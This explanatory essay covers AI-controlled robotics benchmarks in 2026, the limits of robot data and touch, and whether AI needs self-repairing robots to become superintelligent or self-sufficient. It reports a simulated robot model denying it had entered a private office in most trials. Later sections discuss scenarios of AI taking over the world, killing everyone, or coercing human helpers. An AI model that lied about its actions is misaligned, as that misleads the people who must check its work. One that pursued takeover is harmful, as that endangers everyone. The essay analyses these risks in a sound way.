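DeepMind followed in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives these scores:

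| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pack pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvements are large, but the zeros are a little puzzling. Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so either DeepMind made the task harder or it compared the new model with something else. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the tests also included pipetting and a trial in two Mercedes-Benz plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany.

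In that trial, an Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered, how long they took or whether the robot kept up with the line. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 86% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

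The robot also needed several weeks of extra training for this one job, according to 智东西. That is practical for a factory task that will repeat for years, but not for a chemist who changes experiments every week.

### Language models that write robot code

A language model can act as an agent that controls a robot. It looks at a camera image, writes a short program that moves the arm, looks at the next image and corrects the program. Most robot arms already come with software that can move the hand to a given position, so the model mainly has to work out where the hand should go.

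*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported how quickly AI models had improved at operating a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic had asked teams of employees who weren't roboticists to carry out a series of tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 helped one team get more done, but it couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed every task the participants had managed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

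Much of the work in a project like Project Fetch is programming, and the robot dog already comes with software for walking. The project is therefore good evidence that AI can do the engineering a new robot setup requires, but weak evidence about how well AI can control delicate movement. Ilie and colleagues themselves say that language models are far from solving robotics.

In separate tests, Anthropic found that its models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained movement model. On a good run, though, they could slowly walk a robot dog through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove.

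GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was a bigger surprise. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. It produced a very good likeness after five rounds.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared ways of using Astra on a real two-armed robot. When the model chose from a list of ready-made movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test. When it controlled the movements itself from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Each attempt cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust for the model's slow responses.

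### A humanoid that can play the piano but not load a dishwasher

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested the newest language models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model could practise a task five times and keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

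| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The scores are higher than the success rates because models got credit for finishing part of a task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models did very badly at housework. Across 90 attempts, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

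The laundry result may partly reflect the simulator, since physics engines simulate cloth poorly. That doesn't explain the result for dishes, which are rigid. The piano and abacus tasks require only simple movements, and they also require working out which keys or beads to move, which language models are good at.

### Ten times the odds

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now lead. If one model is 400 points ahead of another, the odds are 10 to 1 that it would outscore the other on the same benchmark. The odds are about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0, the best model of October 2024.

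This doesn't mean it is 100 times as capable, because a model that always scored one percentage point more than π0 would have even better odds. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time is more informative. On the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months.

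Playground calculates that the leader's odds of beating π0 have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before that. But two models released eight days apart contributed 281 points, enough to multiply the odds by about five, and two releases are weak evidence of a trend. Models built specifically for robots have improved only at the earlier, slower pace.

The leading language models do much worse on difficult tasks with real robots. Several models ranked differently in simulation than in reality on the RoboDojo benchmark, which has a real-robot version called RoboDojo-RC. According to Playground, the best language model on RoboDojo-RC completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

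Most of that time and money goes on failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. Playground uses the same reasoning to predict that, if the recent pace of improvement continues for a year, the best model will complete nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the older pace, it would complete about a quarter of them. For now, each task the robot completes costs as much as more than two hours of a technician's time at $50 an hour.

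Robot forecasts have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a South Korean minister's 2005 prediction that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Playground's forecast is at least based on measured progress, and the next few model releases will show whether the faster pace was real.

Long jobs are still too hard. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that Fable and Astra both scored zero on physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on real jobs such as making milk tea and working as a cashier. These scores may be consistent with the better results elsewhere, because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps in a job, as it does in a long laboratory protocol.

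### Using both kinds of model together

Developers are also combining language models with robot models, using the language model as a slow planner and the robot model as a fast controller. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has disappeared from view. GPT-6 Astra picks the next step, π0.5 carries it out, and a small third model checks whether the step is finished.

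The system succeeded in 79% of attempts, almost 35 percentage points more than the best comparable published result. On average, an attempt took about 81 seconds and used fewer than four calls to Astra. This is probably much cheaper than having a language model choose every movement. In a laboratory, the language model could interpret the protocol and detect samples that look wrong, while the robot model handled the glassware.

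### A knife for a toddler

A language model that recognises a danger described in text may miss it through a camera. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

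In 62 of 100 simulations of another situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better vision alone wouldn't fix this dishonesty. It would also matter in a laboratory, where scientists need to know if a robot has contaminated a sample or skipped a step.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often a real robot would fail. But the results show that passing a safety test in text is not enough, because a model that can explain why nobody should heat a sealed flask can still heat one if it doesn't see the stopper.

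### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots lack the data that made language models so capable. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. By comparison, Physical Intelligence trained π0 on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over one year.

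A thousand robots working around the clock would take a century to record 100,000 years of data. Goldberg doubted that simulation or internet videos could easily supply the missing data, since simulators model contact badly and videos don't record forces. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, so that they could collect data while working.

The results from 2026 weaken the comparison. Robot models learn what objects look like and what instructions mean from the internet, so π0.7 could make a reasonable attempt at using an air fryer with almost no robot data about air fryers. An hour of reading also isn't equivalent to an hour of robot work, and nobody knows how many hours of robot data would be enough.

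GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 beat specialised robot models on many benchmarks, which appears to weaken Goldberg's argument further. However, Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically to control robots. Language models that are good at coding are usually good at controlling robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher at robot control than its coding ability would predict, which multiplies its odds of winning a comparison by about nine. If training on a lot of robot data explains the difference, these models support Goldberg's argument more than they refute it.

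Goldberg's point still holds for reliability. π0.7 succeeds over 90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 60% to 80% of the time on new ones, and the Mercedes-Benz robot needed weeks of extra training. Goldberg's proposed remedy also looks sensible, since π0.7 benefited from recordings of earlier robots at work. But the gap now matters much less for understanding a new task and planning how to do it than it seemed to in 2025.

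### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba robot vacuum, raised a different objection in September 2025. Companies were hoping to teach humanoids dexterity with videos of people using their hands, but Brooks argued that this could not work because the videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people depend on them more than they realise. In one experiment he described, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match.

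Brooks was right that hands are difficult. The five-fingered hands in the Gemini Robotics 2 tests succeeded less than half the time on four of their five tasks, and DeepMind said this kind of work remained challenging. Screwing in a light bulb illustrates Brooks's point, because a person can feel when the thread catches but a camera may not be able to see it.

But robots have learned more without touch than his argument suggests. π0.7 uses camera images and joint positions, with no touch sensors, and it can fold laundry, make espresso and peel vegetables with simple two-fingered grippers. Camera images usually show whether these tasks are going well, such as whether the robot has missed a fold in a sleeve.

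So the objection still holds for tasks that depend on force, including some of the most important ones in a laboratory. The scientists who judge fuel capsules by feel couldn't hand that work over to π0.7. Many other tasks, like moving plates, opening containers and loading a furnace, depend mostly on position, so the lack of touch is a smaller problem for them.

### Are the bodies or the brains holding robots back?

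Robots could improve much faster if they mainly lack good software than if they need better hands, because software can be copied quickly while hardware takes time to build.

If a person operating a robot by remote control succeeds where the model fails, the robot's body is good enough for the task and the software is at fault. DeepMind ran a similar test with the planning model it released alongside Gemini Robotics 2. According to Utomo, the planner succeeded 60% of the time when it gave instructions to a robot model, and 74% when it gave them to a person operating the robot. Better movement software could therefore have fixed at least some of the failures. The 26% that failed with a person operating the robot could be due to the planner, the robot or the operator.

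In the shirt-folding test, by contrast, π0.7 did about as well as expert operators using the same arms, so there was little gap for better software to close, at least on a first attempt. People folding shirts with their own hands would almost never fail, so much of the difference between 80% and 100% success in that test must come from the arms, the grippers, the lack of touch or the operators' unfamiliarity with the robot.

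People can do skilled work through limited hardware, though. Surgeons have operated for years through da Vinci robots, most of which give them little or no sense of touch. They judge how hard they are pulling by watching the tissue stretch. The surgeons had a lifetime of touching things before they learned this, but it shows that good judgement can make up for a lot of missing sensation. Software is probably still a bigger limitation than robot hands for most routine laboratory work, but probably not for delicate work done by feel.

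### Robot research needs experiments too

Better AI can't improve robot models entirely on computers, because developers have to find out whether a new model works on real robots. The more reliable robots become, the more attempts this takes. To detect a difference between two models with success rates near p, a developer needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

attempts with each model, where d is the difference between their success rates. This is the same rule of thumb that applies to clinical trials.

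| Success rates | Attempts per model | Robot time per model, at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 400 | 20 hours |
| 80% and 85% | 920 | 46 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,800 | 240 hours |

The last comparison would take a developer with one robot ten days of continuous testing per model. A hundred robots could finish those 4,800 attempts in less than two and a half hours. Developers still need physical tests, but those with the money for more robots can avoid most of the wait.

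The tests can also produce training data. Physical Intelligence trains new models on recordings from tests of its old ones, and a version of π0.7 trained without those recordings did worse on every task Ai and colleagues compared. Independent testing would still be valuable, because companies choose which results to publish. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation, tests AI models and robots on real-world tasks. Y Combinator describes it as an attempt to find out how capable robots are outside demonstration videos.

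Someone also has to put everything back after each attempt. If that takes a person one minute, 4,800 attempts require 80 hours of work, no matter how many robots share the attempts. A robot that can unfold the shirt or take the dishes out of the rack itself would save its developers a lot of work.

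## Whether self-repairing robots must come before superintelligence

Robots wear out, and for now people repair them. Some people conclude that AI can't become superintelligent until robots can repair and rebuild each other. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. But this conclusion mixes up three claims about what AI can't do without self-repairing robots:

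- AI can't surpass people at thinking.
- AI can't surpass people at experimental science.
- AI can't survive and grow without people.

Only the claim about thinking is strictly about superintelligence. The claims about science and survival are about what AI could do in the physical world with its intelligence.

### Thinking without robots

Some commenters on AI forums argue that an AI can become superhuman at a task only if its developers have a reliable way to test its performance. Suppose they train an AI to design airliners in a simulator that models every bolt. The AI might soon beat any human team in the simulator, but its real aircraft would crash because the simulator is slightly wrong about how parts wear or how much information a pilot can take in. Once the AI gets a perfect score, more training in the simulator teaches it nothing about real aircraft.

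They think published research wouldn't solve this, because studies often contradict each other and an AI that learns from them will be as confused as human readers. They would like billions of robots to repeat every experiment people have ever done and record the raw data. One commenter calculated from the growth of Amazon's robot fleet that a billion robots were 22 years away. Another objected that the robots would sit broken, waiting for people to repair them. If each of a billion robots needed one hour of human repair a month, the work would occupy about six million full-time technicians.

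Bad data limits what anyone can learn, but a superintelligence only has to far exceed the best humans, who learn from the same data. Suppose the medical literature contains enough information to predict how a patient will respond to a drug 75% of the time. A perfect reader of that literature would beat the best doctors by only five percentage points if they already manage 70%, but by 25 if they manage 50%. In most fields, nobody knows how much human experts have missed.

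Some fields need no new physical data, as Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026. In other fields, people can collect the data. The claim about thinking is therefore probably false, although AI might be only slightly better than people in fields with poor data.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expects superintelligence to come before the robots. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, but it can't act directly on the physical world, which holds it back. So it invests heavily in robotics and creates a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories.

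He compares this to wartime production, but that took longer. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and reached its peak rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944. A superintelligent AI might plan much better than Ford did, but it would still need new machine tools, and suppliers for parts that cars don't contain, such as finger joints.

### Human hands in the laboratory

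The claim about experimental science is more plausible because a superhuman chemist would still have to make and test molecules, and greater intelligence would not narrow Coley's "execution gap".

But humans can do the physical work. Many professors rarely touch the equipment in their own laboratories but can still be better scientists than the students who do. An AI could likewise choose the experiments, direct technicians and interpret the results. It could surpass human scientists this way without any robots, though it couldn't run more experiments than the technicians had time for.

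Robots that need human repair could raise that limit a lot. Suppose a laboratory robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes a technician two hours. Every hour of repair then yields 50 hours of robot work. Even if the robot works at a quarter of a technician's speed, the laboratory gets 12.5 times as much done per hour of human labour. To gain more, it needs robots that work faster, break less often or take less time to fix.

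Broken robots would therefore limit how much experimental science AI can do, but they wouldn't stop it from doing science better than people, provided people kept working for it. If people refused, the AI would have only old data and whichever robots still worked.

### Self-sufficient AI

Opponents of the claim can't appeal to human labor when the question is whether AI could survive, because the claim is about a world without people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines the milestone of self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

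Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair the power grid, the data centres and the robots that do the repairs. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require them to make scientific discoveries far beyond what people know.

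This definition includes self-repair, so the claim about survival follows almost directly from it. But the machines needn't look like today's robots. Cotra suggests that the AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements like carbon and oxygen. People or AIs would first have to develop these machines in a laboratory.

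An AI could be superintelligent for years without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world while they still depended on people for important physical work. Self-sufficiency matters to her mostly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have let AI do. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if people still do the maintenance, there won't be robots in place to take over. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate within a couple of years of the technology being good enough.

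### Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026).

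Lee's main concerns are durability and the cost of repairs. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. Once a prototype has all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

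Six years before the debate, Lee reported that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance labour and thin profit margins slowed the company down, since the robots needed no breakthrough.

There is far more money in making AI chips than in delivering lunch, which weakens the comparison. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that the money would give companies a strong reason to automate chip factories. Lee wasn't sure it would, because the factories have probably already automated most of their routine work and may lack experts more than manual workers.

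Cotra thinks robots are limited mostly by their AI, as self-driving cars were, and that better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful. The Economist reported in August 2026 that Chinese companies had largely mastered the hardware of humanoid robots but not the software, which offers some support for this view.

They also disagree about supply chains. Lee points out that people do small, awkward jobs all over the world, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write both essays and code.

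Lee also worries about tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. But a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so trial and error would be slow even for a very intelligent AI unless it could learn from measurements along the way.

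Cotra also takes seriously a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI directs people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce tiny self-replicating machines. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. Counting robots won't settle this part of the disagreement, which is about how much superintelligence can speed up physical research.

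### Counting humanoids

Cotra asked Lee whether they should extrapolate if humanoid production were clearly doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable once it takes off, but he did not think the same was true of repairability.

Production of humanoid robots has risen sharply. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations that year at 16,000, while Omdia, another research firm, counted just over 13,000 shipments, according to Fortune (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months.

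Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, but the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, as 廖 reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid.

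Counterpoint Research (2026) expects shipments to exceed 50,000 this year, about three times its figure for 2025. The table shows how long production would take to grow from that level to Lee's numbers.

| Yearly growth in production | Years to 100 million robots a year | Years to 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19 | 24 |
| 2 times | 11 | 14 |
| 3 times | 7 | 9 |

If production kept tripling, it would supply enough robots for Cotra's forecast. Industry forecasts are lower. TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 shipments in 2030, which implies that shipments would grow about 1.8-fold a year from 2026. Lee may also require more robots than a minimal AI population would need.

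Most current robots aren't doing the kind of work that would sustain an AI population either. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 put 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to places such as theme parks and shops.

### How long robots last

Hands are a particular weakness. A manager at a robot company told the journalist 彭海斌 (2026, *人形机器人的寿命短板*) that hands bought from Inspire Robots broke after lifting five-kilogram objects about 50 times. A pair cost under 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500, so each lift cost up to $30 in wear. Inspire Robots called this an extreme case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load.

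Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse automation company Geek+, gave a more typical figure, saying that hands from leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand wears out in one to two months. Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer but can't pick up everything in a large warehouse. Geek+ settled on a three-fingered hand, which has more room for sturdy motors and cables.

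Touch sensors are fragile too. Some companies have fitted thousands of them into a robotic fingertip, but *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) says none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

These examples weaken the claim that companies have mastered the hardware, but they don't show that robots will always be fragile, since makers only recently started selling humanoids for factory work. Rodney Brooks's rule of thumb, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is that a robot needs more than ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine, so reaching 99.99% would take over 20 years. The rule fits Lee's forecast well, but Brooks derived it from a period when human engineers made all the improvements.

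### Repair by swapping parts

One forum commenter responds to the worry about broken robots by arguing that repair is mostly a simple procedure. If a computer's screen flickers, its owner can rule out causes by swapping the cable, then the monitor, then the graphics card. Similarly, a robot built from self-testing modules could report which module had probably failed, and another robot could replace that module and rerun the test. If the fault remained, the second robot would try a connected module.

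AI could already do much of the diagnosis. As the commenter admits, the hard part is reaching an awkward screw, sanding off corrosion or holding a probe against the right contact. Newman lists engine repair and stuck bolts among the challenges robots still face.

Robots already build other robots under controlled conditions. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has used its industrial robots to make more of them since the early 2000s. Tesla and Figure AI plan to use robots on the lines that build their humanoids, according to Counterpoint. Some humanoids can swap their own batteries, and Bai and colleagues' agent made a missing vial holder and used a robot arm to install it. But a production line supplies clean parts in known positions, whereas a broken robot may be bent or dirty, or have a stripped screw.

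When a humanoid robot breaks down today, a person usually fixes it. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a van from the Japanese company GMO that carries an engineer to malfunctioning robots.

Swapping modules also requires a supply of new ones. Suppose swapping out a worn-out hand takes one hour of robot labour, and making the new hand takes 100, including mining the metal and running the factories. If each robot works 20 hours a day, the share of robot labour that goes into making and swapping hands depends on how long they last.

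| Life of a hand | Hours worked | Share of labour spent on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of work | 1 | Impossible to keep up |
| A week | 140 | 72% |
| A month | 600 | 17% |
| A year | 7,300 | 1.4% |

With these made-up figures, robots whose hands last only a month could still keep themselves going. Robots can survive without people despite being less durable, as long as they can make the parts and do every step of the repair. Lee similarly concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week. Durability matters much more for how fast the robots could multiply.

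### How fast robots could double

The robot doubling time is how long a stock of robots and factories takes to produce another stock of the same size. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, with people doing much of the work. Its estimate of the doubling time for robots that build themselves assumes today's machines, but with unlimited AI that can control them as skilfully as people control their bodies.

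An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes it would also be twice as productive as the average worker. Its work would therefore be worth 3 × 2 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year. A humanoid costs about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory. If a company spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, the price of each year's robots has to cover only a tenth of it. But if the stock of robots doubles in one year, the price of that year's robots has to cover the full cost of a new set of factories, which makes the factory part of the price ten times as large. Building factories quickly is also expensive. A factory normally takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would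 require one within weeks.

An equation can show the effect of paying for the factory sooner. Let D be the doubling time in years and F the factory's share of the robot's $100,000 price, in thousands of dollars. The robot has paid for its replacement and the new factory space when

240D = (100 − F) + 10F/D

| Factory share of the price | Doubling time | Doubling time if all costs halve |
|---|---|---|
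| $10,000 | 10 months | 7 months |
| $30,000 | 15 months | 10 months |
| $100,000 | 24 months | 17 months |

Forethought estimates one to two years for this stage. It then assumes that half the cost of making a robot is for human thinking, such as design and management, which AI could do almost for free. This assumption brings the estimate back down to about a year or less.

Forethought's other method, which it trusts more, compares what factories produce with what they are worth. Forethought states that American manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions, but the ratio is unaffected and implies a doubling time of about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this by a factor of two to four.

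The method assumes that everything factories make could become new factories and that equipment never wears out. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, replacing it would use $0.54 trillion of the $2.6 trillion, and the doubling time would rise from 2.1 years to 2.6.

Both methods start with robots that work as well as people, which today's robots don't. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) examines the finances of Agility Robotics, which rents out its Digit humanoid for about $102,000 a year and assumes each one lasts five years. If a Digit works 20 hours a day, the rent comes to about $14 an hour, compared with $30.50 for a warehouse worker.

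But the Digit robots at Agility's flagship site, a warehouse in Georgia, took about 17 months to move 100,000 containers. That is 196 a day for the whole site, about as many as one worker moves in a shift. This average includes the early months and possibly a lot of idle time, so it may understate what Digit can do. If a robot works at a fifth of a person's speed, as 钛媒体 assumes, moving a container by robot costs 2.3 times as much as having a person move it.

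A robot working at a fifth of a human worker's speed does about $44,500 worth of work in a year of 20-hour days. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would take 27 months to pay for itself, rather than Forethought's five months, not counting the extra cost of new factories. Working day and night is also difficult because the best humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?*, though robots could swap batteries.

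Short-lived hands would slow the doubling further. In the example above, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 14 months if hands lasted a month, and to three and a half years if they lasted a week.

Forethought gives a doubling time of about one year in most places, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer for the first doublings, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years, even when demand was high and people already knew how to make them.

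Later doublings could be faster, because manufacturers get better with practice. Forethought estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into six years, as in Solomonoff's example, so the doubling time must eventually stop falling at some minimum.

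Forethought puts this minimum at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This is weak evidence about how fast factories could double, because flies and rats eat food that already exists and don't have to make computer chips.

### Factories that copy themselves

A single robot probably couldn't copy itself. As Forethought points out, copying would take a whole set of factories that could together reproduce everything in the set, including the machines that make parts for other machines. Many of these machines would be specialised, and humanoids might be useful mainly at the start, because people designed most existing equipment for human hands.

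The difficulty is making every part the robots need. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a 100-tonne factory for the Moon that would copy itself in about a year, but the group expected to import some of the hardest parts, such as electronics, from Earth. A growing AI population would soon need new chips to run on.

A nearly complete set would be extremely productive as long as people supplied the rest. If robots did 99% of the labour, each hour of human work would support 99 hours of robot work. Without people, production would stop once stocks of the parts that robots couldn't make ran out. Lee expects companies to keep relying on people for the remaining work for a long time, because a specialised machine that does most of a job, with a person to load and repair it, is often cheaper than a humanoid that does everything.

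He does think cheap, reliable humanoids could make up for their bad hands, for example if engineers redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would watch how many jobs machines take over in chip factories and power stations, whether or not the machines look human.

She would also like researchers to estimate how many people the AI supply chain depends on and track the number over time. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands before full automation, since the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If it did, an AI that wanted to take over might need only a small number of willing or coerced helpers.
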